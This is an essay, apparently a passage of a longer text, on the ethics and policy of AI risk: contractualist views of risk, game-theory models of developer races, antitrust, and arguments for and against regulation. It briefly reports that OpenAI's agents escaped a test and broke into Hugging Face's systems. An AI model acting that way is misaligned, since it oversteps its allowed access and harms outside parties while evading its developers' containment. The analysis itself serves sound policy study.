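On the ex post view, the complaints come from the 8,000 people who die. If the system only saves its users time, none of them would lose as much from a ban as each of those people loses from the deployment, so the deployment is wrong. But the same reasoning would rule out most roads. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes this as a dilemma for contractualists. Those who consider actual outcomes find it hard to justify the risks of most public policy, while those who consider only expected outcomes may end up making the same recommendations as cost-benefit analysts.

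The ex ante view also makes the verdict depend on whether the victims can be identified in advance. Suppose a hidden genetic trait determines which 8,000 people the system will kill. As long as no one can test for it, each person can object only to a one-in-a-million risk, and the deployment may be acceptable. If a laboratory then identifies the 8,000, they can object to certain death, and the deployment is wrong, although the same people would die in both cases. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that ex ante views give this information a moral significance it should not have. Such views can also permit terrible rules, such as a lottery that selects a few people for fatal medical experiments, because the lottery might improve everyone's chances of a long life.

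In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) examines the conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Suppose a regulator can pay for only one of two safeguards. The first would remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of 8 billion people, saving 8,000 lives. The second would remove a 50 per cent risk of death from each of 100 factory workers, saving 50. Each worker has a far stronger claim than anyone else, so an ex ante contractualist should save the 50. John thinks the ex ante view captures many people's intuitions about such conflicts but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

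There is also disagreement about what the developer owes afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of a permissible risk should receive compensation, since on that view they had no valid complaint when the developer acted. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. This compromise would give the families of the 8,000 a claim and also recognise that the survivors lived under a threat.

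### The same number of deaths in one catastrophe

Now suppose the danger is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone uses the system to start an epidemic that kills 8 million people. The expected number of deaths is still 8,000. If everyone is equally likely to die, each person's risk is still one in a million.

The ex ante contractualist cannot tell the two cases apart, because everybody's prospects are the same in both. Cost-benefit analysts who count only expected deaths can't either, and Hansson reports that critics have faulted expected-value maximisation for not allowing people to be especially cautious about large disasters. The ex post view does tell the cases apart, but it has trouble with the epidemic. When the deaths are separate, it is almost certain that thousands of people will die and so have a complaint, but with the epidemic there is a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody will.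 Someone who counted only harms that actually occur would nearly always conclude that the developer in the epidemic case had done nothing wrong, although many people would find the epidemic more frightening.

Compensation after the event becomes almost impossible. At $10 million each, 8 million deaths would cost $80 trillion, which is more than half of the world's annual output and more than any developer or insurer could pay. A one-in-a-million chance that all 8 billion people die again means 8,000 expected deaths, but if it happened, no one would be left to pay or collect compensation. Of Nozick's three rules, only a ban or a payment in advance would still make sense.

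There are good reasons to think one catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths. An epidemic that killed 8 million people would overwhelm hospitals and could bring down governments, and human extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. An analyst can include these extra harms in the catastrophe's expected harm, so they do not show that the method is wrong. The remaining disagreement is about whether to take more care over the catastrophe even after counting everything.

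### Applying the tests to AI

The customers of an AI company usually accept its terms, but they can't do so on their neighbours' behalf. Getting actual consent from everyone is impossible for the same reason as with driving. Some philosophers rely instead on the consent people would give if they did not know their own position in society. Hansson doubts that this helps with real risks, because the uncertainty people face in life is different. For example, a shareholder in an AI company already knows that he stands to gain more than most.

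Reciprocity is weaker for AI than for traffic. Two developers who deploy dangerous systems expose each other to similar risks, but a nurse who has never used AI exposes them to nothing comparable in return. If she drives a car, she endangers the people on her street, not 8 billion others. Any fair exchange has to come from the benefits she receives.

She also has little chance of avoiding the danger. She cannot opt out of an epidemic or choose a bank that no one can attack, whereas a user who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it. Her exposure is therefore harder to justify than a user's, unless she gets something valuable in return.

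Supporters of rapid deployment reply that outsiders would benefit too, because AI could speed up medical research. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If the system led to treatments that prevented one in a thousand of these deaths, it would save 10,000 lives every year, more than the 8,000 deaths it was expected to cause in total. It would reduce the average person's risk of dying, and an outsider who understood this might well want the developer to go ahead.

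This is a strong argument against banning the system but a weaker one against a safeguard. If a safeguard would halve the danger without affecting the treatments, it would save 4,000 lives, and the benefits to cancer patients would be no reason to omit it. If it delayed the treatments, some patients would die waiting. At 10,000 lives a year, a delay of more than about five months would cause more deaths than the safeguard prevented, and outsiders would then have reason to object to the safeguard. The argument also depends on the treatments reaching these outsiders. A person in a country with hardly any cancer clinics bears the same risk as one in Boston but may get none of the benefit for years.

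### From a moral wrong to a legal duty

Even if a developer wrongs people by endangering them, it does not follow that the state may stop it. John Kleinig notes, in a chapter included in the course packet *HUL 360* (Burra, 2018), that a man who abandons his bride at the church behaves badly but does not usually commit a crime, and that some real harms are too small for the criminal law.

In *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, a chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that each person must bear a fair share of the work and sacrifice needed to defend society from injury. This is a separate reason to impose some duties on developers. Even one with a perfectly safe model might have to report incidents, because regulators need reports from everyone to recognise a danger.

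A mandate must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would do the job. Nozick applied the same requirement to self-defence, where a person may not use more force than it takes to repel the attack. He added a limit of proportionality:

maximum defensive force = f(H) + r × H

Here H is the harm that the attacker threatens, r is the attacker's responsibility for it, from 0 to 1, and f(H) is an amount of force that rises with the harm and may exceed it. If H is 10 and f(H) is 15, the victim may use force of up to 15 against a sleepwalker and up to 25 against a murderer. The formula is about attacks, not regulation, but it shows why there is still a case for restraining a developer who has good intentions. Those intentions matter more to whether the developer deserves punishment.

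Proportionality also applies to the type of penalty. As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought that criminal punishment, with its public condemnation, was a different kind of coercion from a tax and needed more justification. A fine for a late safety report is therefore easier to defend than a prison sentence.

A developer might demand compensation for the profits it loses under a mandate. Nozick thought the public owed compensation in some cases. If the law bans a man with epilepsy from driving, he can't do something that almost everyone else may do, so the people made safer by the ban should compensate him, for instance by paying for taxis. But Nozick thought a factory's neighbours owed nothing to an owner who was forbidden to use an especially dangerous process, as long as the owner had other ways to earn a living. A frontier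 developer that has to add a safeguard is much more like the factory owner. A blind person who relies on an AI system to read her letters has a better claim to compensation if the state takes the system away.

Finally, whoever imposes the duty needs the authority to do so. Weighing a railway against a game of Russian roulette requires judging their value, and Nozick conceded that without a state there might be no one entitled to do that. He tried to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights, but Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt fails at every step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick later held that a society may enforce only a set of negative rights, which are rights against interference by others. That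 limit could allow a duty not to endanger people, but probably not a duty to share the medical benefits with them, even though sharing the benefits may be what makes the risk acceptable on Hansson's test.

Most people would look to elections and courts for this authority. A national legislature can claim it over developers in its own country, but most of the 8 billion people at risk live elsewhere and cannot vote there. If the legislature permits the deployment, it lets a company endanger billions of people whom the legislature does not represent. If it forbids the deployment, it uses force only against a company under its own laws, but foreign patients who might have benefited have no vote on that decision either.

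## The collective-action case: careful developers are undercut by careless ones

A developer might accept that it owes outsiders protection and still decide not to provide it unless its rivals do too. Testing takes time and safeguards cost money, and a rival that skips both can launch first and take the careful developer's customers. If every developer reasons this way, they may all end up less careful than any would like. People who make this argument conclude that even developers who want to be careful need a rule that binds their rivals too.

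### The argument from inside the industry

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their argument that no single company or country can slow down alone. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking to prepare for coordination, not to slow down immediately. The letter therefore supports the claim that developers face a collective-action problem more than any particular mandate.

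Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was among the signatories listed by the programmer Willison, and he soon went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's dangers worse. He proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but Amodei thought some coordination between companies would need government support. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it also covers those "unwilling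 to cooperate voluntarily".

OpenAI, which had resisted regulation, asked Congress for binding rules in the same month. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* quotes OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, as writing that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The company wanted common testing standards, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and mandatory reporting of serious incidents, but only for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Lehane's stated reason was the speed of development, not the danger of being undercut. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* comes closer to the collective-action argument by proposing both joint action by developers and government measures that "shift incentives".

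Anthropic's conduct fits the argument fairly well. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research on future models, but Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company that fears being undercut would accept a short delay alone and a longer one if its rivals had to accept it too, but so would a company that wanted a reputation for caution without giving up much.

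### A game with two developers

Game theory shows how two developers can both prefer a careful industry and still produce a careless one. In the table, developers A and B each choose whether to be careful. Each number rates the outcome for one developer, where higher is better, and excludes the effects on anyone else.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
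| **A is careless** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful or 4 by being careless. If B is careless, A gets 0 by being careful or 1 by being careless. A does better by being careless in both cases, and so does B, so each gets 1 when they could both have had 3 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the industry.

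If the law penalises carelessness, the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Carelessness gains a developer exactly 1, whatever its rival does, so any expected penalty above 1 makes care the better choice. With an expected penalty of 1.5, a careless developer gets 2.5 against a careful rival, when being careful would get it 3, and −0.5 against a careless rival, when being careful would get it 0. If the regulator catches only a quarter of offenders, the fine has to be more than 4.

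When the penalty deters both developers from being careless, neither is penalized, and each gets 3 instead of 1. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. But the developers are better off with the rule only if the burden of complying is smaller than this gain of 2. If compliance reduces each developer's payoff by 2.5, each ends up with 0.5, less than the 1 it got when both were careless.

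Developers who face each other repeatedly may not need a penalty. Suppose each stays careful until the other is careless, and after that is careless forever. A developer that cheats then gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round. Staying careful is the better choice if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. But the threat works only if developers can detect each other's carelessness. It also fails if they think the next model will decide the contest. That belief is more plausible if AI systems may soon build their own successors (recursive self-improvement).

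### When assurance is enough

The dilemma depends on a careless developer getting 4 against a careful one. Suppose it gets only 2, because customers and staff leave. Each developer now prefers to be careful if the other is careful, because 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to be careless if the other is careless, because 1 is more than 0. Shared care and shared carelessness can therefore each last once established. Economists call this an assurance game, because each developer mainly needs to be sure that the other will be careful.

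The payoffs determine how sure they have to be. If A assigns probability p to B being careful, A expects 3p from being careful and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from being careless. Being careful is therefore better for A when p is more than one half. An inspector who raises A's confidence from 40 to 60 per cent could change A's behaviour without imposing a fine. In the original game, an inspector who only reported his findings would not change A's behaviour, because A would be careless even if it were certain that B was careful.

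Amodei thinks good safety practices attract enough talent and customers to change the incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". But this is an executive's account of his own company's influence, and he accepts that the race to the bottom is also real. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job, and objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race to superintelligence by competing at the front of it.

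Amodei's embedded evaluators would provide the assurance, and he describes them as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. But thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators the same full access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. A law could require that access. In an assurance game, this might be enough, without the state setting a safety standard or approving each release. In a prisoner's dilemma, the state would also have to penalise developers for what the evaluators found.

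### Racing for a single prize

The two-developer game treats care as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models degrees of care in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and picks a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI turns out safe. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. If another team wins safely, a loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 1 minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

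If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford only this much safety, up to a maximum of 1:

winner's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the follower has 0.6, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake it by choosing just under 0.3, and would rather have a 30 per cent chance of a safe victory than lose. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.2, the highest that gives the follower no reason to overtake it, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall to 60 per cent.

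Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's nearest rival is usually closer in capability. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Knowing the teams' capabilities can also increase the danger. When neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, because the leader doesn't know how close its rival is. An inspector may therefore help by telling developers about each other's safeguards, but may make the race more dangerous by revealing how close they are in capability.

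These percentages come from a model in which a team with no safety is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. The model shows why a small lead matters, and Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei sees American frontier developers as rarely more than a few months apart. The model also shows why the leader might welcome a mandate. If the law required both teams to have a safety level of at least 0.9, the same team would win, but the chance of disaster would be at most 10 per cent.

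### One developer's mistake or weak safeguard

A group of developers can release something dangerous even if none of them is greedy or in a hurry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five developers could each release the same unsafe model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41 per cent. With twenty developers, that chance rises to 88 per cent.

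The solution is to pool their judgements. If at least three of the five had to agree before anyone could release the model, the chance of a mistaken release would be less than 1 per cent. Giving each developer a veto would be safer still, but it could block a safe model. If each developer had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking a safe model dangerous, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them blocked it. These figures hold only if the developers make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty test, they will tend to be wrong together, and asking more of them will help much less.

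Sometimes a group's protection depends entirely on whoever does least. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) imagined an island where each resident builds a dyke along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so a resident gains nothing by building higher than that. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link public good. Herd immunity, by contrast, can survive some refusals to vaccinate.

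Protection against misuse can depend on the model with the weakest safeguards. Suppose three equally capable models refuse 99, 99 and 60 per cent of requests for help with a biological weapon. Someone who can use all three will choose the third, so raising the first model's refusal rate to 99.9 per cent would barely help. A rule that raised the third model's rate to 90 per cent would help far more.

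Hirshleifer found that free riding is less of a problem with weakest-link goods, because a resident who lowers his dyke floods his own land as well. Neighbours who all want to stay dry are in something like an assurance game. But this holds only if the owner of the lowest dyke has enough to lose. A developer that would bear only a tiny share of the damage from an epidemic has little reason to match its rivals' safeguards.

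Other safety measures need only one good contributor, and Hirshleifer called goods of this kind best-shot goods. If one developer discovers a reliable way to detect deception by an AI system and publishes it, the rest can use it. Making every developer do the same research would waste money, so the collective-action case for a uniform rule is stronger for safeguards than for research.

### When developers are content and outsiders pay

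Developers can harm outsiders even when neither is free riding on the other. Suppose two companies sell systems that make fraud easier, and their customers don't care. Each company gets 5 when both are careless and 3 when both are careful, and neither could do better by being careful alone. The public loses 20 from their carelessness. Neither company wants the other to change, and neither wants a rule. If a rule required care, each company would lose 2 and the public would avoid its loss of 20, a net gain of 16. The case for this rule comes from the externality alone, and the companies' opposition is no evidence against it.

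The reverse can also happen. Two shops that compete on price may face the same payoffs as in the table, with "careful" replaced by "charge a high price". Each shop would get 3 if both kept prices high, but each has a reason to undercut the other, so they get 1 each. Their customers benefit from this dilemma, and competition law forbids the shops from agreeing to keep prices high. To decide whether the state should help competitors cooperate, we therefore need to know what happens to everyone else as well as the competitors' own payoffs.

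The collective-action case is therefore incomplete without the economic or moral one, but it explains why well-meaning developers may still be careless and why some of them might support a law that restrains them.

### An agreement instead of a law

If developers would all gain from being careful, they could in principle agree to it among themselves. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a joint commitment to slow down could look like an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation, and that existing protections for joint research cover it only partly. Developers also have little official guidance. The blog aicentral reports in *The “Safety” Cartel* that the US authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in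 December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, as Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Lehane thought no exemption was necessary. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) that Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been cooperating on safety for several weeks. He gave no details of this cooperation. The details matter because competitors who share a method for testing models run much less legal risk than competitors who agree on when to release them.

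Critics see the proposed exemption as permission to form a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, who told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended for safety's sake. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a company that has already accepted a burden, such as admitting evaluators, gains an advantage if the state imposes the same burden on its rivals. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

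This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't refute the safety argument, since a measure can both help a company and protect the public. It is a reason to examine each form of cooperation separately. Companies that agree to share accident reports can still compete on price, quality and speed. An agreement on when to launch new models delays products that customers want, so it needs much stronger evidence that the delay makes anyone safer.

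Private agreements are also weak because they bind only the companies that join. If three developers agree to be careful and a fourth refuses, the fourth can still undercut them, and each of the three still has a reason to cheat. Statements of support are even weaker. InfoCom reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call in September. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back new releases. Hassabis's support for a slower pace did not commit Google to one, though the releases do not show that Google was careless.

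A statute avoids both problems. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other, and the law also binds companies that would have refused to join one. Companies can still lobby for a statute that suits them, but legislators have to debate it in public and can consider the interests of people who would have had no say in a private agreement.

### Developers in other countries

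A national law can cover foreign companies that sell their systems in the country, but it can't easily control what they do at home or stop people from downloading a model that a foreign company has published. InfoCom reports that Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, saying China could move ahead. In the original game, this would mean that careful American developers get 0 while a careless Chinese developer gets 4. Amodei accepts part of this argument. In a June 2026 interview with Good Morning America, he said a pause would work only if all countries and AI companies agreed to it.

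He proposes preserving democracies' lead, partly through export controls, so that their developers can slow down without falling behind. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that this would provide "breathing room". He estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new generation of American models had to wait 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait at all, a nine-month lead would disappear after three generations. A duty to report accidents would barely reduce that lead. Foreign competition is therefore a stronger objection to long delays than to most other safety measures.

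Export controls may also do little to make the other side more cautious. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. In one version, both players would rather pause but each fears the other will cheat, as in the assurance game. In another, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. On that reasoning, showing Chinese officials evidence of dangerous incidents might do more for safety than denying their companies chips.

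Even governments that want an agreement need a way to check compliance. The newspaper points out that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground. AI training is more like an underground test, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside the building could tell the difference, but rival governments may not let them in. The United States and China have taken a smaller step by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

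How much a national rule achieves without foreign cooperation depends on the kind of danger. If anyone can download an equally capable foreign model that helps people make biological weapons, stricter safeguards on American models will do little to stop a determined attacker. But with accidents inside companies, each developer's care reduces the danger whatever the others do. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each have an independent 10 per cent chance of a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is 19 per cent. If an American law halves the American developer's risk and the Chinese developer changes nothing, the combined chance falls to 14.5 per cent.

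## The case against new mandates: courts, competition and existing law

Many opponents of new mandates accept that AI can hurt outsiders. Some think courts, customers and existing laws already give developers enough reason to be careful, or that a regulator would do more damage than it prevented. Others think people have exaggerated the danger. New evidence of danger could change the minds of this last group, but not of opponents who already accept the danger and would rather rely on lawsuits.

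### Lawsuits instead of licences

In September 2026 David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Amodei and Altman to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly on the most capable models, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. He added that they would face "massive product-liability exposure" if a model enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably. He therefore saw no need for the government to approve models before release.

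Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, relies more on engineers and customers. *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) reports that he told a conference in September that safety was an engineering problem, not a legal one, and that market forces would stop companies from releasing unsafe products. But in an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, he also said that the government should apply the many laws and regulations that already exist, and that the answer would be to shut labs down if they really could not contain their experiments. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, at a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles, he wanted lawmakers to regulate products. Under that approach, a system that reads X-rays might have to meet the rules for medical devices, while the general-purpose model behind it would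 face no rules of its own.

Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026) quotes Clément Delangue, who runs the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as saying that the legal system for cyberattacks "is already working well today" and mainly needs enforcing and adapting. He has more reason than most to want new rules, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. But Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, so he and Huang share some commercial interests.

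The case against new mandates also has a left-wing version. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* accepts that sensible regulation would be desirable, but argues that the people now running American government departments could not be trusted with it. It recommends civil suits and state prosecutions instead, with the threat of prison for executives.

The market forces Huang cites are weakest in the cases where outsiders most need protection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were not a product that customers could stop buying. The duopoly Sacks describes does not remove the fear of being undercut either, because two competitors are enough to create a prisoner's dilemma.

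In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but denies that this is an argument against regulating them. He points out that aviation has, and needs, both liability and regulation. He also quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who says governments already apply standards, verification, incident reporting and liability together to cars, planes, drugs and finance. The European Union is also combining regulation and liability. It has an AI Act, and its strict product-liability rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

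Marcus had the same argument with Senator Josh Hawley in the US Senate in May 2023. Hawley said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that nobody knew how some existing laws applied to AI. He now counts Hawley as a supporter of both liability and regulation.

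Marcus is right that supporting liability is not by itself a reason to oppose a mandate. Someone who wants only liability has to show either that liability would make developers careful enough or that a mandate would cost more than the extra care is worth. The first depends on whether victims can prove their cases and whether developers can pay damages.

Some opponents of mandates also oppose making developers liable. In *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, Solowey, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes a bill that would hold AI providers responsible when their users break financial law. In *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, Howell (2024) compares AI developers with carmakers. The law does not blame a carmaker when a bomber drives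 one of its cars into a crowded market. If it did, Howell argues, carmakers would sell only to people they could strictly control, and the public would lose many good uses of cars.

Her comparison works best when a stranger deliberately misuses a model that its developer no longer controls. It doesn't cover a developer's own agents attacking another company, because no independent user comes between the developer and the harm. Even carmakers have to fit brakes that work. Anyone who opposes both developer liability and mandates needs to say who would have a reason to prevent accidental attacks like these.

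### Doubts about the danger

In June 2026 Sacks compared the fear of AI with the fear of climate change, saying both were presented as imminent catastrophes that required government intervention. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him as saying there was "very little evidence to support it", though he was open to evidence. But he also described Anthropic's Mythos model as being at the level of a cyber weapon, so he did not doubt that AI created serious cybersecurity problems.

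In September he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic", and argued that politicians had a reason to stir up fear before an election. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that he also told developers not to build what they could not control. Huang has dismissed claims that AI will destroy the world by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Fight Splits the Industry in Two Camps* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown in the same week as Huang's conference speech, though this does not mean he opposes every safety rule.

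All three run or advise businesses or governments that want AI to grow quickly, and Nvidia sells the hardware. But developers who warn of catastrophe also have commercial interests, so either side's motives don't show who is right.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that agents can escape a test and break into other people's systems, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. Someone who finds talk of extinction absurd can still want developers to report break-ins, because the case for reporting depends only on the smaller danger being real. Doubts about extinction count much more heavily against measures that only an extreme danger could justify, such as a long pause.

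### Both sides of a harm

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase thought that economists who followed Pigou were wrong to ask how to restrain A from harming B, because protecting B also harms A. In one of his examples, a confectioner's noisy machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner, and the noise was a problem only because the doctor had built his consulting room against the confectioner's wall. Coase wanted to compare the total results of each arrangement and avoid the more serious harm.

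Suppose a new AI model can find flaws in the old software that some hospitals use, and attacks exploiting them would cause an expected $30 million of harm to the hospitals. Restricting the model would prevent the attacks but cost its developer and users $50 million in lost work. Repairing the hospitals' software would also prevent them, for $10 million. A regulator who looks only at the developer might require the restriction, imposing a $50 million cost to avoid a $30 million loss. Repairing the software would have the lowest total cost.

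If bargaining cost nothing, the repairs would happen whoever was liable, and the law would determine only who paid for them. A liable developer would pay the hospitals $10 million to make the repairs, because that is cheaper than paying $30 million in damages. If the developer were not liable, the hospitals would pay for the repairs themselves. This is the Coase theorem, though Coase stressed that real bargaining is often expensive and that the legal rule then affects the outcome.

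Bloomberg Opinion's *Who should be held liable for AI’s harms?* argues that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Nobody blames an email provider when robbers use email to plan a bank raid. Sometimes, though, the developer can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hugging Face could strengthen its defences, as could every other company on the internet, but OpenAI could have stopped the attack at its source by containing its own agents.

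Coase also warned that regulation costs money, and that the officials who write the rules are fallible, face political pressure and have no competitors. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everybody. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), the company says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. Whatever the order did for security, it also cut off Americans who were entitled to use the models.

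However, the Commerce Department did this without any new AI safety law, so leaving the law unchanged would not keep officials out of decisions about models. A new statute could require them to give notice and reasons. In the autumn, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but allow companies to challenge the decision in federal court.

Coase thought regulation was especially likely to help with a nuisance such as smoke, which affects so many people that private bargaining would be too expensive. A diffuse risk from AI is even harder to bargain over. His argument requires a regulator to compare the alternatives, including doing nothing, but it does not show that doing nothing is best.

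### Rules that suit established companies

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines. It had not allowed any new major airline to start since its creation in 1938, which suited existing airlines.

Stigler's explanation was that each producer has more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $2 a year each and earns four established companies $50 million each. The companies will pay for lobbyists and lawyers, but a customer who spent an afternoon fighting the rule would give up time worth more than the money she could save. This is how regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates, can happen without anyone taking a bribe.

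A safety rule can protect established companies simply by imposing a fixed cost. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. Howell suggests that rules could also favour developers of closed models. A developer that must monitor every use of its model and be able to shut it down cannot publish the model for others to adapt. Companies that sell access to closed models would therefore lose much less than companies that give their models away, and she suspects this is why some developers do not mind regulation.

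Since 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he called a proposed body for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Some competitors share his suspicion. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the AI company Cohere objected when Anthropic called for developers to set joint safety standards.

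Exempting small companies, as OpenAI proposes, would partly meet this objection. A start-up would pay nothing until it became a serious rival, but would then face the full cost. The exemption would therefore protect small companies better than it would protect competition at the frontier.

Stigler's logic also counts against having no new mandates. A person with a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI accident has as little reason to lobby as the customer who loses $2, while a developer that would have to pay for a safeguard has a strong reason to fight it. Concentrated interests can therefore also block rules that the public needs. An established company's support for a mandate is a reason to check whether smaller rivals could afford to comply and whether a cheaper rule would protect the public equally well.

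By November Sacks was more worried about politicians than about companies. He predicted that a federal AI department would block the release of models until companies had dealt with officials' complaints about "disinformation". A general power to approve models could be abused in this way, but a duty to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons would give officials much less room to interfere with its political output.

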